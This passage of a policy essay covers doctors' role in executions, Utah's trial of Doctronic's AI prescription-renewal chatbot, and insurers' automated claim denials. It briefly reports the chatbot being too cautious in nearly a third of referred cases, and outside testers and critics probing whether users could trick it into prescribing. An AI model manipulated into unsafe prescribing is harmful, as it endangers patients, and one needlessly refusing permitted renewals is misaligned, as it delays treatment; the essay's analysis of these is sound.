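Five volunteers cannot represent everyone who does this work, but court records show that they were not unusual. By 2009 doctors had supervised executions in Georgia, monitored prisoners' consciousness in Oklahoma and attended every lethal injection in California. Alper thinks doctors take part more often than is known, because secrecy laws hide their involvement. In a separate article, summarised in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Physician Participation in Lethal Injection Executions* (2025), he argues that states exaggerated how hard it was to find willing doctors. His view helps defence lawyers, who wanted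 courts to require medical supervision and had to show that doctors would provide it. States had the opposite incentive, because a judge was less likely to require a doctor if none would come.

Surveys partly support Alper. In a 2001 survey cited in Truthout's *Practicing Medicine on Death Row*, 41% of doctors said they would assist with a lethal injection or carry one out. Emanuel and Bienen noted that the usual reason was a sense of civic duty. The proportion who would actually take part is probably much lower, because agreeing on a questionnaire is easier than turning up at a prison.

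Executions can continue even when very few doctors are willing to take part. After a court demanded an anesthesiologist in 2006, Missouri wrote to nearly 300, and none agreed. By 2008 the state had told a court that its execution team included one. The refusals had delayed executions, but a single acceptance was enough to let them resume, because one doctor can serve a whole state.

The right to refuse is also less secure for prison doctors than for outside doctors, who lose only a fee if they refuse. Gawande reports that states recognise the right even for prison employees, but Human Rights Watch found that refusing had considerably harmed the careers of some prison doctors.

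### Methods that need fewer doctors

A state that cannot find a doctor can use other staff or change the procedure so that it doesn't need one. Prisons have used nurses, paramedics and technicians, whose professional associations disapprove just as the AMA does. In 2008, in *Baze v. Rees*, the Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's three-drug procedure, which did not depend on an anesthesiologist. The following year Ohio switched to a single drug, which removed the danger that a prisoner would be paralysed but still awake. That danger had been the strongest argument for having an anesthesiologist in the room.

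Executions can go worse without doctors' help. At the first lethal injection, in Texas in 1982, two doctors attended, having agreed only to pronounce death. Staff persuaded one of them to examine the prisoner's veins, but both refused to advise on the injection. The warden then prepared the drugs wrongly, and one of the doctors reportedly said he could have pointed out the mistake.

Drug companies proved harder to replace than doctors. In 2011 the only American manufacturer of the usual sedative stopped making it, after Italian authorities demanded assurances that none from its plant in Italy would be used in executions. The European Union then restricted exports of drugs that could be used for lethal injection. States switched to other drugs, bought from small pharmacies whose names they kept secret, and revived old methods of execution or invented new ones. Alabama carried out the first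 execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024.

On 1 July 2026 Idaho became the first state to make the firing squad its main method of execution. *Idaho releases protocol for execution by firing squad* (Luck, 2026) traces the change to repeated problems with lethal injection, including the failed attempt to execute Thomas Creech in 2024, when staff could not insert an intravenous line. KOOL 96.5's *What Idaho's New Firing Squad Law Means For Executions* also mentions difficulty obtaining drugs. According to East Idaho News' *Idaho will soon turn to firing squad executions* (2026), the shooters are volunteers from law enforcement, and their names are secret. The procedure still includes a sedative and a medical team leader, so Idaho has reduced but not eliminated its need for medical help.

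In 2017 the cardiologist Sandeep Jauhar wrote that discouraging doctors from taking part would not end the death penalty and might bring back harsher methods that needed no medical skill. Idaho only partly supports his prediction, since drug shortages and a failed injection influenced the state at least as much as reluctant doctors did.

### Machines that spread the responsibility

States have also tried to make killing easier for the people who do it. In the 1980s Fred Leuchter, a Massachusetts equipment maker, designed a machine to deliver lethal injections, and states including Missouri, Illinois and Delaware adopted it. Stephen Trombley's *The Execution Protocol* (1992) follows Leuchter and the machine's use in Missouri. Two staff members each pressed a button on the machine, and a computer selected which button took effect and kept no record of which it was. Firing squads had long given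 one shooter a blank for a similar reason, so that each could hope he had not fired a fatal shot.

Leuchter had no engineering licence, and in 1991 he settled a Massachusetts complaint that he had practised without one. States had bought his machine to replace the work of medical staff, though engineering's own rules should have kept him from practising. Most of those states later went back to injecting by hand because they feared that a machine would fail.

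*Idaho's New Firing Squad Prepares to Fire* (Irving, 2026) reported in April that Idaho was looking to automate the shooting. The plan the state published in June used human volunteers instead. Someone would still have had to give the command to a remotely operated gun, but that person would not have had to aim at anyone.

A judge and jury had already decided that the prisoner should die, and both machines only made the sentence easier to carry out. Leuchter's computer still weakened accountability, because it hid which of two people had caused the death. It also made refusal less likely, since a guard who would not inject a prisoner might agree to press a button that perhaps did nothing.

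The device that Fogel asked about in 2006, a reliable monitor of consciousness, would have changed more. With one, California could have answered the judge's concern about pain without hiring an anesthesiologist. Morales might have died with less risk of suffering, but he would probably have died that night, because the state would not have depended on anesthesiologists who could walk out. The AMA's rule forbids doctors to inspect, test or maintain lethal injection devices, but engineers and technicians are free to do so.

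### Who should be able to stop a lawful sentence

Supporters of the death penalty object that a profession has no right to veto a punishment that elected legislators authorised, a jury imposed and judges upheld. Doctors are unelected, and voters cannot remove them. In 2006 a spokesman for California's attorney general accused opponents of seeking orders that only licensed professionals could carry out, knowing that medical ethics forbade those professionals to comply. Alper's evidence that many professionals took part weakens the accusation, but the tactic would work wherever they refused.

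The usual reply is that declining a job is different from forbidding others to do it. The two anesthesiologists withdrew from Morales's execution but claimed no authority over his sentence, and California remained free to hire someone else or use another method. Carl Coleman, a law professor, told The Christian Science Monitor that professions may hold ideals beyond the minimum the law requires. Licensing doctors to treat patients also does not obviously entitle a state to their help with executions.

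This reply is weaker when a medical board punishes doctors who are willing to take part in executions. A board's power comes from the legislature, and North Carolina's board was using that power to obstruct another of the legislature's laws. The state's Supreme Court had good reason to say that legislators should settle such a conflict, whatever one thinks of executions.

People tend to judge these refusals by what they think of the act being refused. In February 2006, the month of Morales's scheduled execution, legislators in at least a dozen states were considering bills to let medical staff refuse to provide treatments on grounds of conscience. Someone who welcomes a pharmacist's refusal to supply a drug but resents an anesthesiologist's refusal at San Quentin, or the reverse, needs a reason other than disliking one result. One possible reason is that a refusal deprives a patient of something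 but usually gives a condemned prisoner more time.

Litton argues that whether doctors should help with executions depends partly on whether the death penalty is moral, a question the AMA and many of its critics try to leave out. If justice requires some executions, the case against helping with them is much weaker. If capital punishment is wrong, doctors have a reason to stay away, but they may still have a reason to attend for the prisoner's sake.

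Carlo Musso, a doctor who has taken part in executions in Georgia, opposes capital punishment but defends his role by comparing a condemned prisoner to a dying patient whose "cancer is a court order". He says he would want someone like himself there if a relative were on death row. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan answers that a doctor with merciful motives can still be complicit in an unjust killing. Musso himself has said that making executions look medical probably makes the public more comfortable with them.

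## Prescription renewals: Utah lets AI act without a doctor

Since January 2026, a company called Doctronic has been running a trial in Utah in which an AI chatbot judges whether to renew residents' existing prescriptions. Doctors must approve every renewal at first, but the state has agreed that they can later stop doing so. Few people object to ordinary renewals, which are a mild case compared with abortions, assisted deaths or executions. They became contested in Utah mainly because no doctor would be deciding.

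### A promise not to enforce the law

Utah let AI renew prescriptions under SB 149, a 2024 statute that created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy with power to temporarily waive legal requirements for companies testing AI in any industry. The state did not repeal the rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe, and it did not license the software. The office negotiates a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with each company. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions two earlier agreements, one for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and one for software that helps diagnose dental conditions.

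Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. The signed text, the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), still has "draft" in its heading. The licensing division promises not to take action against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence, provided the company follows the agreed procedure. The promise lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Either the office or the company can end the arrangement at any time, for any reason.

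The division also promises not to discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be its "named prescriber" and who has no direct contact with the patient or another health professional. A pharmacy could therefore receive a prescription in the name of a doctor who never looked at the case. In ordinary practice, a doctor could be disciplined for rubber-stamping a prescription this way.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Bressman argues that the software counts as a medical device under guidance from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such devices. Utah and Doctronic treat it as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Kirk Cullimore, the state senator who sponsored the 2024 law, summed up their position as "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication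 Renewals*. He added that automation would support human judgement and not replace it, which is true of the trial's first phase but hardly of its last. The FDA has not intervened. In July Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought its permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

### From selfie to pharmacy

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has no refills left for lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. On Doctronic's website she confirms that she is in Utah, uploads her ID and a selfie, and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The company must tell her that she is dealing with generative AI and explain how to complain to the state, and she must acknowledge this before going further.

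Under the agreed procedure, she then photographs her pill bottle or its label so that the software can match the name and read the dose. The software also checks Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

Next the chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about her allergies, her other medicines, any recent illness and any laboratory tests she should have had. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the software approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It is not allowed to change the dose or start a new drug. The prescription goes to her pharmacy with a label identifying it as AI-generated. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less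 than 30 minutes.

The patient's own doctor receives no notice of the renewal. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that patients are responsible for telling their doctors, although a doctor with a connected records system could find the renewal in Surescripts.

### What the figure of 250 counts

The agreement sets out three phases, in which doctors gradually do less.

| Phase | Patients covered | What doctors review | When |
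|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals | Afterwards, in a monthly sample |

News reports disagree about how many renewals the first phase covers. Medical Economics (2026) described it as 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the agreement refers to "the first 250 patients" and does not divide them by drug. Because one patient may renew several prescriptions, doctors could review many more than 250 renewals before the phase ends. A later agreement that lets another company, Legion Health, renew some psychiatric drugs may have added to the confusion. Under that agreement, the first 250 are requests rather than patients, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

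The state has said that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two starts, so reaching 250 patients is not enough. Seven months after the launch the trial was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and no move to phase two appears to have been announced by early December 2026. Doctronic's founders had hoped for tens of thousands of patients in the first year. Either far fewer people have used the service, or officials have kept the first phase going well past 250 patients. The original 12 months ran out in October, so the trial can continue only with an extension.

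In phase one, the AI decides whether to renew a prescription and a doctor signs off. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors are in the loop but "the AI is still doing all the work". The AI starts to replace doctors in phase two, when they still check every case, but only after the AI has acted. Utah has authorised AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor, but the latest evidence suggests Doctronic's software has not yet done so.

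### A licensing board without a vote

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, eight of them doctors and three physician assistants. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because a patient's dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without that reassessment, a patient might spend years on outdated treatment.

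The state refused the next day. The heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was already reviewing every renewal, so the trial met the normal standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They offered to share data with the board but reminded its members that they served "in an advisory capacity".

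The officials also complained that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting, which they said sidestepped the purpose of the state's open-meetings law. Yet the licensing division had signed the agreement more than ten weeks before the board learned of it from the news.

The daily review by doctors was a fair reason not to suspend the trial that week, but it did not address the board's main objection, which was to letting AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Utah's officials could decline the board's advice, whereas North Carolina's corrections department had to go to court to overcome its medical board's opposition to doctors taking part in executions. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that members were in effect told "you don't have a say in it". The AI office has since set up a joint working group with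 the board.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

The agreement leaves injured patients free to sue Doctronic, but the company tried to use its terms of service to limit what they could win. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) objected to a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In the terms, the company also denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

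The office pointed out that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement for which patients can sue doctors. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap, after the terms had been in place for four months of the trial. A court might have refused to enforce the original terms, but a patient who read them could easily have concluded that suing was pointless. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, Utah officials later listed "terms and conditions updates to clarify liability" among the improvements to the trial.

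Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice insurance policy for AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient would be paid, but someone must first establish who was at fault. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law and a member of Utah's advisory group on healthcare AI, said courts had not settled how to decide fault, mostly because nobody had brought them the question. She has also criticised the agreement as murky about Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors, according to TechTarget.

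Professional discipline largely no longer applies. The software has no licence to lose, and the state has promised not to discipline a doctor who merely lends a name. A doctor who reviews a case in phase one does more than that and can probably still be disciplined, but doctors will review fewer and fewer cases as the trial advances. The state's main remaining threat is to cancel the agreement, which could hurt Doctronic badly because it hopes to expand to other states.

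### Missing records

Most renewals involve little moral filtering, because nobody expects a doctor to ask whether a patient deserves blood pressure pills. Contraceptives, which are on Doctronic's list, are a partial exception, because some doctors decline to prescribe them on moral grounds. The agreement gives the software no moral grounds for refusing. A doctor mainly adds a clinical judgement about whether the patient should still be taking the drug.

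Doctronic tries to supply that judgement with rules. Its system must send a case to a doctor if the answers conflict, if the patient's condition seems complicated or if the patient asks. The agreement lists 192 drugs and excludes all controlled substances. The AI office says the list also leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

Rules like these depend on the information the software has. Surescripts shows what a patient has been prescribed but not a recent kidney test or the notes from a hospital stay. The office's memorandum gives the example of a patient on an antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which may make the drug unsuitable. The software won't have the diagnosis unless the patient mentions it, whereas a doctor with the full medical record could see it.

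The office replied that ordinary renewals often involve little information too. Doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with a brief look at each. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. But the office admitted that a pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency doctor can examine them, and that records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service is for.

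The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's records or provide a free video appointment with a doctor. It chose instead to have the company recommend these steps and record why patients declined. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and the office feared that a strict rule would shut out the people the service could help most.

The office's case for the softer rule had two weaknesses. It reasoned that the drugs for which records matter most were already off the list. But in the same memorandum, it proposed that patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, should have current laboratory results on file before each release, and that patients on one diuretic should have a blood test. The office also justified the rule by citing the doctor's review in phase one, which is temporary, though the rule could outlast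 that review.

The memorandum's other safeguards were more substantial. Patients on those three clotting drugs would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. They would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and then twice a year. The system could no longer renew short courses of steroids, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, would come off the list. According to the later slides, one drug has been removed and officials have clarified the process for others. If Doctronic follows all these rules, doctors will keep a regular role only for the riskiest drugs.

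Patients can also lie to the chatbot. Critics quoted in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) feared that people with addictions would manipulate it into prescribing. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office judged that typical users were well protected and that the system reliably blocked controlled substances, the drugs most open to abuse.

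### Who can still stop a renewal

In phase one, a reviewing doctor can stop any renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor who finds a mistake can contact the patient, who may already have started taking the pills. In phase three, doctors will never see most of the renewals the software approves.

Pharmacists will then be the last professionals able to intervene. The agreement lets them refer any AI-generated renewal to a Doctronic doctor. It does not change the rest of pharmacy law, so they can presumably still refuse to dispense a drug they think is unsafe. But a busy pharmacist has little reason to question a familiar repeat prescription, and usually knows less about the patient's recent health than the patient's own doctor, who could object but will not have been told about the renewal.

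Doctors who disapprove can refuse to work for Doctronic, but this would hardly slow the company down. It told the state that it had more than 100 doctors in Utah, and by phase three it would need only enough doctors to handle referrals and check a small sample of renewals.

### The first five months

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, Fierce Healthcare reports. For the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Out of 100 requests, the software would approve 72. The first doctor would want more information on six or seven of these, and about two would get neither doctor's approval.

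The 97% figure is biased upward because a second doctor examined only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second look could only raise the rate of agreement. The 91% figure is more informative, and state officials say the doctors agree with one another about as often. But the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered. If a patient had left out a new diagnosis, the doctor and the software would probably have made the same mistake. Automation bias could also have made the doctors more likely to agree. The state has begun an independent review.

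The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, objects that agreement rates alone cannot show that renewals are safe. Serious harm from a renewal is probably rare, so a small trial can easily miss it. If none of 250 patients came to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After about three months, the state had heard of no serious incidents. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the risk as at most "minor-to-moderate" in cases where doctors and the software disagreed.

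The software recommended against renewal in the other 28% of cases. Doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of the clinical cases it referred to them. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That change may well be right, since needless referrals waste doctors' time and delay treatment. But the company has a commercial interest in renewing prescriptions, and it can adjust how often its software declines to renew them.

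When the trial became public in January, a state spokeswoman told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. The figure probably came from a study by Doctronic's own scientists, which the company cited in its proposal to the state. They compared the AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care video appointments and found that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them and the leading diagnoses in 81%. These patients had new complaints, so the study did not test whether the AI could tell when a long-standing prescription had become unsafe.

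### Easier access and missed warnings

Supporters argue that slow renewals already harm patients. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. In Medical Economics, the company gives the example of a person who runs out of blood pressure pills, waits three weeks for an appointment and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke.

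Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Most of those deaths have little to do with renewals. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription filled, including for people who can't afford the drug, whom a faster renewal wouldn't help. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements to later phases. It had heard anecdotally that people liked being able to use the service at night and in other languages.

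Doctors reply that a renewal is also a chance to notice changes in a patient's health. Smith told The Philadelphia Inquirer that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their condition or medical history is different. For instance, someone taking a blood thinner may have developed a stomach ulcer and could bleed dangerously. John Whyte, who heads the AMA, told Fortune that medicine depends on "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as on reaching an answer.

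Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their income and jobs. Doctors' associations do have a history of trying to keep work for doctors, but that does not make Smith wrong about ulcers. A better argument against the doctors is that many do not reassess patients at each renewal. Doctronic's proposal cites an AMA article on how doctors can save two hours a day by renewing long-term prescriptions for a year at a time. If a yearly review is enough for a stable patient, longer prescriptions would solve part of the access problem without AI, and it would be hard to argue that every 90-day refill needs a doctor's judgement.

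The dispute therefore depends on what the AI is replacing. Doctronic's service may be worse for a patient whose own doctor reads the chart and asks a few questions. A patient whose request would otherwise wait in a queue for a hurried signature may get more careful questioning from the chatbot, and a patient with no doctor might otherwise go without the drug. The trial has not yet measured how many of its users fall into each group.

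### From renewals to first prescriptions

When Utah's officials defended the trial in April, they stressed that Doctronic's software was "strictly prohibited" from starting new prescriptions. In October the state let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to write first prescriptions for acne, in a service that starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the state approved two more trials at the same time, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

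Acne is rarely dangerous, but letting AI write first prescriptions for it is a bigger step than letting it renew them. When Doctronic's software renews a prescription, a doctor or other licensed prescriber has already examined the patient's problem and chosen the drug. With a first prescription, that hasn't happened, so once doctors stop reviewing cases beforehand, no professional will have assessed the patient at any point. Mello had warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which approval for a modest use of AI quickly leads to a much larger role than anyone had planned.

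More may follow. In slides for the licensing board, officials asked its members to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. This would involve the board much earlier than it was with Doctronic, though still only as an adviser. The state has also brought in outside evaluators for its healthcare trials (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

### Licensing the software

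A waiver is temporary, and Utah negotiates each one with a single company. Several proposals would replace these waivers with a permanent licence for AI. Bressman wants a central body to set national standards that every system must meet before it treats patients, as happens with doctors' training. He objects that companies in Utah define their own benchmarks, persuade officials to accept them and study the results later. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, three American health policy scholars, have also argued for licensing clinical AI.

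Some states now require that a doctor make the decision when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment, but legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of these bills follow a model from the Cicero Institute, whose founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the software company Palantir. If each state sets its own requirements, they could form the patchwork that Bressman wants to avoid, and companies could start wherever the rules are easiest.

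Utah is considering a licence too. One of four long-term models in its slides follows the stages of a doctor's career. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce the rules. This would address much of Bressman's criticism, but it depends on the FDA, which has so far stayed out of the Utah trial.

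H.R. 238, a bill in Congress, would change federal drug law so that AI could count as a practitioner able to prescribe. The system would need both authorisation under state law and clearance or approval from the FDA. That is stricter than Utah's arrangement, under which Doctronic started with only the state's permission. The bill had not left committee by April 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

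## Insurance denials: doctors who sign what software recommends

Doctronic's software in Utah mostly recommends giving patients what they ask for, whereas American health insurers have long used software to help decide when to refuse to pay for care that a patient's own doctor ordered. That refusal is the contested act here. Many states let insurers refuse on medical grounds only if a doctor makes the decision, and that doctor usually works for the insurer.

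### Only a professional may say no

Under prior authorization, insurers cover a service only if they approve it in advance. They can also review a claim after treatment and refuse to pay it. In both cases, they often ask whether the care is "medically necessary". Arizona's definition, as summarised in the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2175*, covers care that a licensed provider gives to prevent or treat illness or to prolong life, but excludes experimental treatment. Doctors can honestly disagree about a case because the definition doesn't specify how likely the care must be to help.

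California allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse a request as medically unnecessary. *California SB 1120* (2024) requires the insurer to give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. In Arizona, a medical director licensed in the state must sign and explain each refusal of prior authorization.

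Neither state requires a doctor for an approval, so a clerk or a program can give one. A reviewer who won't sign a denial therefore helps the patient, at least until the insurer finds another doctor to sign it.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a lack of vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay, and one of its medical directors signed the letter. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that the same director had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

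Cigna used a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company listed certain tests and treatments and the illnesses for which it would cover each one. A program flagged claims that didn't match the list, and medical directors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Every month the company sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many claims they had handled.

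Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It also said that PXDX sped up payment for routine screenings and never kept anyone from getting care, since the patients had already been treated. Those patients still received the bills. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, replied that the company had been paying these claims before PXDX. An internal presentation from 2014 supports him on at least one test, for nerve damage. Cigna was then paying every claim for that test without review, and expected to refuse more than 17,800 a year once it added the test to the list.

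Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. Van Terheyden did, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside doctor overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor had apparently looked at the records and still decided poorly, so having a doctor read the records does not guarantee a fair review.

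PXDX was more than ten years old and worked without anything people would now call AI. As with Britain's pre-signed abortion forms, a doctor's signature met the formal requirement even though no doctor had judged the case. Maryland's insurance regulator said that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law.

A congressional committee then asked Cigna for documents. According to a later ProPublica report, the committee's chair noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to ordinary Medicare, appealed about a fifth of refused prior authorizations and won about 80% of those appeals. About one refusal in six was therefore overturned. The 80% success rate doesn't mean that 80% of all refusals were wrong, since people tend to appeal when they have a strong case. Two Cigna members in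 California sued the company in 2023, arguing that PXDX violated the state's requirement of a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, as The Hospitalist reported. A federal judge let part of the case continue in 2025.

### How many doctors a real review would need

The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or roughly 3,000 each working day. At 1.2 seconds each, a day's refusals would have taken about an hour.

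Suppose a real review takes ten minutes, long enough to open the record, read why the patient's doctor ordered the test and check the insurer's policy. Three thousand reviews a day would take 500 hours, which is full-time work for about 63 doctors. At three minutes each, they would still need 19 doctors. Reviewing all 300,000 of Cigna's refusals for ten minutes each would have taken 50,000 hours, compared with the 100 hours its doctors spent.

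Cigna would probably not have hired those doctors. It expected to save about $2.4 million a year by refusing the 17,800 nerve tests, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said an ordinary refusal, which a nurse screens and a medical director then reviews, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. If the law had forced Cigna to review each claim properly, continuing to pay for the tests would have been cheaper.

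Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team behind PXDX, defended it on much the same grounds. He said that manual review would add to the cost of insurance and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. He may be right about some of the tests on the list, but a system that doesn't use patients' records can't identify which patients needed them.

AI changes this calculation because it can read the record. If a program summarises each file and a doctor spends two minutes on the summary, about 13 doctors could handle 3,000 claims a day. Patients would get a decision based on their own circumstances, which they never got under PXDX. But the doctor would see only what the program had selected. Insurers could also afford to refuse many small claims that they now pay.

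### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a lawsuit over a more sophisticated program called nH Predict. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses the program to forecast how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with a large database of earlier patients. The family of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, say they paid for about a year of nursing home care after UnitedHealth stopped covering it. They and other families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the forecasts in place of doctors' judgement.

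UnitedHealth says this rests on a "faulty premise" because nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. But a forecast can control the outcome even if a doctor makes every decision. Reporters at the health news site STAT found in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. An employee under such a target has a reason to end coverage on the predicted day, even if the patient has not recovered.

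A Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase fits the families' account but doesn't prove it, since the company could have tightened its policies for other reasons.

The judge dismissed several of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract, because the company had promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. To win on this point, the families need to show that doctors did not really decide, whether or not the forecasts were accurate.

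The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors, and on how it assessed, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended when care should end. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the program's source code or data. The company told the court that thousands of current and former employees had taken part in decisions to end coverage, so it may be hard to identify one person responsible for a patient's case.

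The case was still far from a trial in the second half of 2026. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the families' deadline for expert evidence on whether to treat it as a class action to 14 September. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that patients had overpaid for their insurance, according to the families' *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). By early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether nH Predict replaced doctors.

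### Laws that require a human decision

California passed SB 1120 in 2024, after news reports about insurers' algorithms. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, said in a statement from his office that an algorithm "does not fully know and understand" a patient's medical history. The California Medical Association, the state's doctors' association, sponsored the bill, according to its *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024). The requirement for a licensed professional was older than the bill, which mainly spelled out what that professional and the software must do.

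Under SB 1120, software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional who makes that decision must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Any software involved must also use information about the individual patient, not only data about groups. Regulators may inspect the software and fine an insurer for each failure to comply. A system like PXDX would break these rules, since the doctors who signed its denials saw no patient records.

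The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely "solely" on anyone else's recommendation. It doesn't list what the doctor must read, so a medical director who glances at one page of the record before accepting the software's answer could claim not to have relied on the software alone.

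An earlier version of the Arizona bill went further. It would have banned the use of AI to refuse care and made it unprofessional conduct for a doctor to refuse care without an individual review, putting the doctor's licence at risk. Legislators removed both provisions, and the final text doesn't mention AI. The bill's sponsor still described it as a step "to halt the use of AI in medical decision-making" in the Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims*.

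*Can AI Replace Doctors?* (Cristante 2026) lists Texas, Nebraska, Pennsylvania and Connecticut among the states with similar laws. The laws differ in how much software may contribute to a refusal. Nebraska says AI can't be the only basis for a refusal, which allows it to be the main basis. Texas forbids insurers' reviewers from letting an automated system make a refusal, even in part. Read literally, that would stop a doctor from giving any weight to the software's recommendation, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a doctor had done so.

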